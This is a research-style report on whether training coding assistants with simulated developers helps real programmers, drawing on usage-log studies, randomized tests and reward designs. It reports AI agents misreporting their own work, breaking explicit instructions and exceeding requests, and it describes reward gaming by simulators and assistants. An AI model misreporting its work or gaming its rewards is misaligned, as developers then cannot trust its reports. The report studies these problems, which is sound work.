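Other measures could change the interpretation. If programmers say they prefer the role-played version but it wins only half the pairs, the training improved its manner but not its work. If it ties with the tests-only version and both beat the untrained model, the benefit came from practice at coding. A low win rate for the role-played version wouldn't mean that training with a better simulator can't help real programmers, particularly if the fine-tuned version beat the role-played one. If the role-played version wins but its users do much worse on the quiz, it may be better suited to temporary scripts than to code the programmer must maintain for years.

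## Reading usage data for evidence of transfer

The experiment above needs 1,340 tasks from paid programmers, but the companies that sell coding agents already have records of millions of sessions. If training with simulated developers makes agents work better with real ones, those records might show fewer corrections or fewer abandoned sessions.

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, save a log of every session by default. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 of these logs from 43 developers. Each log contains the developer's messages, the agent's commands and their results, with timestamps. Researchers can use such logs to study how people steer an agent, when they interrupt it and when they give up. But the logs usually leave out what happens outside the agent, such as a developer reading the code, repairing it by hand or switching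 to another tool. They also don't show how the model was trained.

### How often agents ask and developers object

Baumann and colleagues studied the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, which developers had chosen to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Developers interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, so they did one or the other 50.2% of the time, about 16 times as often as Claude Code asked for clarification.

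The ratio may overstate how much more the agent should ask, because pushback is a broad category. It includes messages that supply missing information or redirect the approach, so a developer who sees a first version and adds a detail can count as pushing back. A language model also gave 87.5% of all SWE-chat sessions a success rating of at least 50 out of 100, so many objections must come from sessions that went fairly well. Those ratings are probably too high, because the data leaves out sessions whose work the developer threw away. If such sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

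By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

The two studies probably count different things. SWE-chat's example of a clarification uses the AskUserQuestion tool, which shows the developer options. Agents called this tool 8,601 times over about 229,000 prompts, or once every 27 prompts. That rate is close to 3%, which suggests that the SWE-chat figure counts only questions asked through the tool. Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and sort the reasons for each stop into much broader categories.

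| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
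| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Suppose Claude Code ends an ordinary message with "Should I also cap the fee?" Anthropic's method would probably count this as a stop, but a count of tool calls would miss it. If the developer replies "yes, at 500 cents", the reply might count as a correction under SWE-chat's labels, because it supplies missing information.

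Other differences may contribute. Anthropic's data comes from late 2025 and early 2026 and includes private work, while SWE-chat covers public repositories from February to September 2026. The agent's models and features changed over that time. Anthropic also warns that Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before editing anything, may affect how often it asks questions. The published figures are not enough to separate these effects.

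The mix of users also affects usage data. In Anthropic's data, people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving everything in advance.

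A growing product could therefore appear to improve even though the agent has not changed. If new and experienced users each account for half of all turns, the interruption rate is 7%. If new users' share rises to three quarters, the rate falls to 6%. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so such shifts are realistic.

Abandonment also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 19% of those by apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The work also changed between October 2025 and April 2026, with the share of sessions spent fixing broken code falling from 33% to 19%.

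### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers object to. They combined an early release of SWE-chat with an enlarged version of the public chat files behind *Programming by Chat*, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. GPT-5.4 found 29,896 possible cases, and a second check kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

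A case can belong to more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| What the agent did | All cases | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
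| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

ColBench trains an assistant to find out what a request leaves out, but an unclear or incomplete request was a cause in only 15.4% of these cases. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. In the largest category, the assistant didn't follow instructions the developer had already given, such as not to ask for confirmation or to make only a minimal change. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped with most of those. The 15.4% is approximate, because GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time and it couldn't determine a cause in 26.9% of cases. Still, an assistant could become much better at asking questions and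 most of the breakdowns in these logs would remain.

The study also shows how much the reported rate depends on the definition. Tang and colleagues found only about 5 breakdowns per 100 user turns on the command line, although more than two thirds of those sessions come from SWE-chat, whose early release put pushback at 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues use a stricter definition, and one breakdown can involve several objections, so a company could truthfully report either figure.

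In code editors, the rate was about 13 per 100 turns. This difference doesn't show that command-line agents are better, because the two groups used different agents for different tasks, and the command-line sessions were mostly more recent. Developers in an editor may also make smaller requests and check each result more closely.

In 90.5% of cases, the breakdown wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no damage to the software. Only 9.3% of cases had a resolution visible in the log. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after an objection 91.5% of the time and without one 3% of the time. Corrections that developers make in the editor don't appear in the conversation, so the logs understate how often people repair the agent's work themselves.

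Breakdowns became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken instructions and misreported work made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than it rewards following instructions and reporting honestly. That would fit the weaknesses of test-based rewards, but the logs aren't enough to confirm it. The share would also grow if only other kinds of breakdown became less frequent. For example, if there are 10 broken instructions and 10 coding faults per 1,000 turns, broken instructions make up 50% of the total. If coding faults fall to 5, that share rises to 67%, even though agents break instructions just as often.

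### Pull requests that nobody corrected

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened between August and November 2025, after a developer had assigned it an issue. The study counted a comment as an intervention if it tagged Copilot and set it to work again. There were no interventions in 58% of the pull requests, and in the rest the median was two exchanges.

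Of the pull requests in that 58%, developers closed 38% without merging them, merged 24% with extra commits of their own, and merged only about 39% with nothing but Copilot's commits. That last group is 22% of all the pull requests in the study, so the 58% overstates how much of the work needed no correction.

The count of interventions leaves out the work developers do after closing a pull request. In one case, Copilot edited 14 files and the developer closed the pull request without a comment, then solved the problem by editing two files. In another, the developer corrected a name once and closed the pull request, then assigned the same issue to Copilot again. Copilot made the same naming mistake in each of three attempts. The two examples that developers merged without any intervention or extra work both corrected typos.

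Pull requests with interventions were more likely to be merged (78% against 62%). Feedback may have improved the code, but developers may also have given feedback only on work they thought worth saving. The count of interventions also leaves out untagged complaints from reviewers, because since August 2025 Copilot has responded only to comments that tag it. In one case, Copilot reported that its work was complete because it didn't have access to a reviewer's untagged comments.

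### Four ways to halve the number of corrections

Suppose a company's agent completes 100 tasks a week. Sixty are hard, like the late-fee function with its unstated maximum, and 40 are easy, like fixing a typo. The agent makes a mistake in 60% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, which gives 36 + 4 = 40 faulty results. Developers notice 30 of these faulty results. They report 20 of those 30 to the agent and fix the other 10 themselves.

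A few months later, the log shows only 10 corrections a week. The table gives four possible reasons, again with invented numbers.

| What changed | Faulty results | Noticed | Corrections in the log | Faults nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The agent makes half as many mistakes | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Developers check less | 40 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Developers fix more faults themselves | 40 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
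| Only 20 of the 100 tasks are hard | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The log looks the same in the last four rows. If developers check less, the number of unnoticed faults rises from 10 to 25 while the agent appears to be improving. If an expert reviewed all the code, the company would find these faults, but it still couldn't tell a better agent from easier tasks, because those two rows are identical. It would also need to know how hard the tasks were.

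Anthropic's internal data is more informative than a count of corrections alone because it also includes success rates. From August to December 2025, its employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because employees were checking less, although Claude judged both the difficulty and the success. The data doesn't show whether the model, the product or the employees' skill was responsible for the change.

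### When review absorbs the gains

An agent can also help programmers write code faster without helping their company deliver more software. Chen and Stratton studied 718 firms, comparing changes in those that had adopted an AI tool with changes over the same period in those that hadn't yet. After firms adopted coding agents, programmers added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests.

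The firms did not complete significantly more work. Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues, which are pieces of work whose code has gone into use, and ruled out an increase of more than 12%. They found no sign that the issues had become larger. They attribute the lack of a significant increase to the slower reviews, which held up the extra code.

For example, an invented team's reviewers have 50 hours a week and need 30 minutes for each pull request, so they can review 100. With an agent, the programmers submit 123 a week instead of 100. If the agent's code takes 33 minutes to review, the reviewers finish only 91. The programmers' logs show a 23% gain in submissions, even though the team completes 9% fewer pull requests.

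The same problem could make simulator training look better or worse than it is. An assistant that learns to produce drafts quickly might look good in session logs but make more work for reviewers. If it learns to ask about a project's conventions instead, it might save reviewers time despite looking slow in the logs.

Comparison groups are essential for findings of this kind. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents and found that code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes occurred among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Without this comparison, agents would have seemed responsible. The faster reviews don't necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton, who studied companies rather than public repositories and measured changes relative to firms without agents.

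Even a good comparison of this type measures the effect of adopting an agent, not the effect of training it with simulated developers. To isolate the effect of that training, researchers would have to compare agents that differ in no other way, and commercial products always have other differences. Claude Code and Copilot, for example, have different models, interfaces, users and typical tasks. Successive versions of one product are a closer match, and METR is comparing them in a pilot that gives outside researchers summaries of Claude usage. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the sample of about 250,000 Claude Code conversations spans a model release. METR's early results, which Anthropic describes as preliminary, suggest that newer models save people more time. But a new model usually brings many changes in training at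 once, and people who switch to it immediately may differ from those who wait.

### A randomized test in deployment

A company could settle the question by training two versions of its agent from the same base model, one with simulated developers and one with tests only, as in the experiment above. It would then randomly assign customers to a version and run both at the same time, with the same interface, price and speed.

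Random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of novices and experts, and of easy and hard tasks, so a clear difference in outcomes would come from the training. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning single sessions because it keeps a developer's experience with one version from affecting results for the other. It also captures the extra work that poor code often creates for a colleague who reviews it.

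Companies have enough users to detect effects that a paid experiment would miss. Suppose half of all sessions end with code that the developer commits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 51%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.01² = 39,200

independent sessions with each version. Assigning whole teams would raise this number, but Anthropic's study of expertise alone drew on about 235,000 people.

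Even with randomization, developers might check one version's work less, because the training itself might teach the agent to write more reassuring summaries. As in the paid experiment, the company should measure review time and have blinded reviewers judge the code. The reviewers would need a random sample of changes from both versions, including sessions without complaints. With 1,000 changes from each version, the company could detect a difference of about six percentage points in acceptance.

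As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published such a test of simulator training. The closest is Cursor's A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions, of its coding model Composer 1.5. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the new version was trained on the reactions of real users, not simulated developers. It also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

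## Changing the training to improve transfer

Cursor could train its model on users' reactions because it already had users. A research group without a product has to improve the simulated developer or the reward instead. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, but have tested only a few by having people use the resulting assistants.

### Making simulated users less cooperative

To simulate difficult users, Shim and colleagues first have a language model write a cooperative message. Their program may then cut the message off partway, shorten it to a few words, or add an unrelated remark or an angry complaint. In another version, the user also asks for things the assistant cannot do. A tracker records which details have reached the assistant, so if a message breaks off before the user gives a date, the user supplies it later.

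The table shows the success rates of three assistants on ColBench's backend tasks.

| Simulated user | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 50.3% | 46.1% | 29.4% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 49.4% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| Digresses | 46.2% | 39.0% | 23.3% |
| Loses patience | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 46.9% | 40.1% | 23.8% |

Digressions and incomplete messages lowered every model's score by 3 to 7 points. Requests for unavailable services raised Qwen's score by almost 7 points, so a user who seems difficult doesn't always make the task harder.

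Digressions and incomplete messages from simulated users lower an assistant's success rate more when a program adds them in steps than when the simulator's prompt only describes them. On travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded about 93% of the time with cooperative users, 87.6% with users prompted to do both, and 76.1% when the program added both in steps. Nine annotators judged the step-by-step version more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

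Shim and colleagues also trained a small booking assistant on examples of successful conversations. After training with cooperative users only, it succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative users but 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Training on an equal mix of the difficult behaviors raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%. But the same simulator produced the training and test conversations, so the result is weak evidence that the gains would carry over to other simulators and no evidence that they would carry over to people.

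### Searching for the users an assistant handles worst

Hand-written behaviors include only the difficulties that designers think of. The search by Xie and colleagues finds others automatically. In each round, a language model reads an assistant's conversations and rewrites the user's persona to expose a weakness found in them. The search keeps the new persona only if it lowers the assistant's score without breaking the task.

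They ran a separate search for each of seven models. On ColBench, the share of hidden tests passed fell for every model, by a median of 18.2 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, from 77.8% to 50.0%, and MiniMax-M3 the smallest, from 76.6% to 72.8%. Since each model was tested with a different persona, these drops are a poor guide to which model is most robust.

The check that the task remains intact is essential. In the library example, if a simulated developer gave the maximum fee as 400 cents, every assistant would fail, and training with that developer would teach nothing useful. Human reviewers examined 150 failures from across the benchmarks that had passed the automatic checks. They considered the task valid in 148 and found a definite mistake by the assistant in 143.

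The check also made the personas more effective on new tasks. In telephone-company customer service, personas from the full search lowered GPT-5.4's score by 25.3 points, while those found without the check lowered it by 10.5. Xie and colleagues suggest that the check steers the search away from tricks that work only on particular tasks.

The effect of these personas depends on which language model plays them. When other models played the user in the customer-service test, the drop shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5. An assistant trained with such a persona might therefore learn to handle only one model's version of a difficult user, so having several models play each persona would be safer. Xie and colleagues used the personas only for testing, so it is unknown whether training with them helps.

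### Training the simulator on human behavior

The fine-tuned simulator that Suh and colleagues tested with people learned to predict users' next messages. This training shows a model what people write but not why. Three projects from 2026 use other training signals.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) first trains a simulator to predict the next message. The simulator then learns to write a private thought before each message, using ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. Finally, it practices a range of simulation tasks. One of these calls for 13 kinds of realistic behavior, including adding requirements bit by bit, judging the work by unstated criteria and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The reward for this task depends on whether the behavior appears, comes at a suitable moment, sounds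 natural and fits the facts.

Most of these behaviors are missing from ColBench's simulated developer. *MIMESIS* simulates them, but its simulated user is a customer contacting a support agent, and customers have no code to inspect or run.

Phan and colleagues also checked whether simulators make tasks as hard as people do. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 63.6% of real users. Its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading general models played the customer, and about 48% with two small models that had no special training. With simulators trained to act as users, its success rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. Task difficulty also matters for training, because an agent trained with GRPO learns little from a task when nearly every attempt succeeds.

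They then trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with *MIMESIS*, using the same learning algorithm. The eight training and test environments included travel planning and persuasion. The agent trained with *MIMESIS* scored higher with each of nine simulators that were not used to train either agent, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. This is good evidence of improvement with other simulators, but no people used the agents.

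A further step, which Phan and colleagues call coaching, raised the average to 31.1. After a conversation, another model reads the simulator's private thought and next message and writes a note on how the assistant could have done better. In the library example, the note might say to ask whether fees have a limit. Training then goes back over the assistant's original message and gives each token the weight

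g = σ(β[log p(token with the note) − log p(token without it)]),

where σ is the logistic function and β sets how sensitive the weight is to the note. With β = 1, a token that the note makes twice as probable gets a weight of 2/3, and one that it makes half as probable gets 1/3. The assistant doesn't see any notes after training. The notes are only as good as the simulator's thoughts, which are a language model's guesses about a user.

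Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a particular person. A language model acting as judge sees some of the person's past messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems far more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

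r = (min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell which reply is human, and the simulator gets a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all give a reward of about 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because the simulator learned to game the judge in early experiments, and a reply that looks much more human than a real one is probably exploiting the judge's biases.

In a test with 360 people, participants had to pick the real reply. In chats with an assistant, they mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a simulator rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 52%, so the advantage appeared only in chat.

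The third signal is written criticism, which can identify faults that a numerical score can't, such as being too polite or too predictable. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a judge scores the simulator's attempt and explains what was wrong with it. The simulator then writes a second attempt with the criticism in its prompt, and GRPO compares the scores of both attempts. If the second scores higher, training makes the simulator more likely to produce it even without the criticism.

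The resulting simulator, Ditto, averaged 0.73 on ten tasks, compared with 0.68 after training on scores alone and 0.53 before training. On the two tasks that involved playing a chatbot's user, criticism raised the score from 0.86 to 0.93 on one and from 0.68 to 0.71 on the other. The criticism came mostly from GPT-5-nano, a small language model, so Ditto may have learned to produce what that model judges to be human behavior.

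### Why a simulator can sound human and teach little

These studies did not use the Turing-reward simulator or Ditto to train an assistant, and how human a simulator seems is a poor guide to how well it would train one. Suppose an assistant shows the late-fee function without its maximum of 500. A judge could find the replies "nice, looks good" and "30 days gives 675?? should stop at 500" equally human. But every attempt is likely to fail the hidden tests after the first reply, while some attempts will fix the mistake after the second, which gives GRPO different scores to compare.

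A simulated user can sound human while saying something very different from what the real person wrote. One version of Wang and colleagues' chat simulator scored 4.26 out of 7 for human likeness, slightly above the score for being indistinguishable from a person, but only 4.7 out of 100 for similarity to the person's actual message. Low similarity isn't always a fault, because people could say many different things at the same point in a conversation, but an assistant can learn a programmer's requirements from a simulated message only if the message contains them.

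A reward for simulators could directly test whether they can tell good work from bad. The simulator would read good and bad versions of the same work and earn the reward only for objecting to the bad one. The paired agents in *SWE-WhatIf* could supply some of the examples.

### Crediting useful questions

Other remedies change the reward instead of the simulator. *InfoPO*, the method of Kong and colleagues, credits a question by how much the reply changes the assistant's next message. If the user's reply is oₜ, the conversation before it is hₜ, and the assistant's next message consists of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the reward is

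rₜ = (1/L) Σₖ [log π(yₖ | hₜ, oₜ, y₁…yₖ₋₁) − log π(yₖ | hₜ, ∅, y₁…yₖ₋₁)],

where ∅ is the placeholder that replaces the user's reply.

Suppose the assistant asks about a maximum fee, the simulated developer says it is 500 cents, and the assistant's next message is 40 tokens long. Four of those tokens deal with the maximum. Each has a probability of 0.90 given the answer and 0.05 given the placeholder, while the other tokens have the same probability either way. The reward is 4 × ln(0.90/0.05)/40, or about 0.29. If the assistant asks about damaged books and the developer doesn't know, the reply hardly changes the probabilities of the tokens in the next message, so the reward is close to zero.

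The method weights this reward most heavily when all attempts at a task have the same test result, and less as their results diverge. Kong and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered on ColBench. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Information reward without the test reward | 28.5% |
| Both, with a fixed balance between them | 46.6% |
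| Both, with the changing balance | 53.4% |

An assistant rewarded only for information learns to gather it without learning to write much better code.

The assistant could also game the reward by asking broad questions that draw long answers. Kong and colleagues checked the tenth of turns with the highest information reward and found that 58.8% were specific questions and 12.4% were broad ones. Broad questions became much more frequent with a fixed balance, so the changing balance seems to limit this gaming. The full method took about 1.6 times as long to run.

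The information reward doesn't depend on whether the information is true. If a programmer carelessly said that the maximum was 600 cents, the question could still earn about 0.29, even though the code would fail. Such mistakes should be rare in training because ColBench's simulator answers from the reference code. The reward also doesn't account for the programmer's effort in answering the question.

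### Charging for the user's effort

Subtracting a penalty from the test reward for each question the assistant asks brings the reward closer to the question's value to the programmer. But the penalty has to be about the right size, and its effect depends on the learning algorithm as well as the number the designer chooses.

With GRPO, even a tiny penalty can strongly affect training. Suppose all five attempts at a task pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, minus a penalty for the effort they require from the user. Four lose 0.002, and the fifth loses 0.007 because it asked one more question. The average reward is 0.997 and the standard deviation is 0.002. GRPO weights each attempt by its difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the first four get +0.5 and the fifth gets −2. It therefore discourages the extra question as strongly as it would discourage the only failure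 among five attempts.

When every attempt in a group passes, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can magnify a small penalty for asking questions. This happens more often as the assistant improves, so a penalty that does little early in training could end up teaching it never to ask. One way to avoid this is to subtract the penalty without dividing it by the standard deviation, so that it stays as small as the designer intended.

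Programmers rated the agent from *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* higher than its untrained version, but its training combined such penalties with other rewards, so we can't tell from the study what effect the penalties had.

### Learning from users' replies

The most direct way to avoid a simulator's mistakes is to learn from real users. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as the training signal. For example, a model that had seen a programmer's reply "undo that, test it first" in advance would have been less likely to commit the code untested.

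The method works out this difference for every token. If x is the conversation, o is the user's next message and yᵢ is a token in the assistant's reply, the token's weight is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)/π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)].

Training makes tokens with a positive weight more probable and those with a negative weight less probable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains, so the words after "yes" receive negative weights. If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a new arithmetic question, the weights are close to zero.

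The model can update after every reply or learn later from stored conversations. For their test with real users' messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues used about 14,000 stored conversations, most of which contained some feedback. The table shows three of the benchmark scores for Qwen3-8B after this training, and the same scores after training on an equal number of unfiltered conversations.

| Benchmark | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Unfiltered conversations |
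|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Difficult mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more in general helpfulness, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 in mathematics and coding. Training on users' replies seems to help a model follow requests more than it helps it solve hard problems. That could still help programmers, whose most common complaint in one large study was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. However, no users tried the retrained models.

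The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the adapted model in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference. The same quick adaptation could let a user gradually steer the model toward unsafe behavior. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the method alone can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempted manipulation.

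The method could also penalize useful work when programmers change their minds. In the sales example, the programmer sees a rough chart and writes, "Forget sales. Show me returns by product." A model that had known this in advance would probably not have drawn the sales chart, so the chart's tokens could receive negative weights, even though the programmer thought of returns only because of the chart. The method could also miss real mistakes when programmers quietly repair the code themselves, since they send no message to learn from.

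Cursor trains on users' live reactions, which capture some information that messages leave out, such as whether a user accepts a suggestion. Its test of Composer 1.5 found small gains and is the only randomized comparison here that involved programmers doing their own work. But under the simplified reward that Cursor uses to illustrate its autocomplete training, completing an obvious word that users accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a useful ten-line suggestion that they accept half the time earns 0.25. A model could therefore game this reward too, by offering mostly trivial completions.

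Developers' past sessions can be turned into written instructions for coding agents, which requires no retraining. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* summarized the preferences of 13 developers and gave each summary to agents working on other tasks from the same person. A language model scored the replayed sessions. Personal instructions raised the average score in six of eight combinations of models, but only one gain was statistically significant. In the combination studied most closely, the score was 65.3 without instructions, 67.6 with the developer's own, 67.8 with another developer's and 68.4 with general ones drawn from everyone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from advice that suits many developers, so instructions may help even when there is little data on each person.

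### Costs and evidence compared

| Remedy | Cost | Data needed | Privacy | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult or evolved personas | More simulated conversations; evolved personas also need a search | Tasks with known answers | Little risk | Annotators checked realism or failures; nobody used an assistant trained this way |
| Simulator trained on human behavior | Training a second model | Real conversations, sometimes with users' reported thoughts | Messages may be private, and a simulator of one person could impersonate them | Gains on writing tasks in Suh and colleagues' study; none shown for code |
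| Reward for information | About 1.6 times the running time | Nothing extra | Little risk | None |
| Charge for effort | Very little | An estimate of how much questions burden users | Little risk | Higher ratings from programmers who could see the fix, after training with several rewards |
| Learning from users' replies or reactions | Low for each example, but needs a product with users | Logs or live use | High risk, since messages can contain private code; needs consent | Small gains in Cursor's randomized test |
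| Written instructions from past sessions | Low, with no retraining | Several sessions per developer, or a shared pool | Depends on whose sessions go into the instructions | None; simulated developers only |

Testing all of these remedies with programmers would be expensive, so researchers could first drop any that bring no gain with simulators the assistant wasn't trained with. A simulator fine-tuned on programmers' messages and a penalty for effort would be good candidates for the first human tests, since people have preferred assistants trained with similar methods and neither remedy needs a product with millions of users. Researchers should test the two in separate versions of the assistant, because otherwise they again couldn't tell which one produced a gain.
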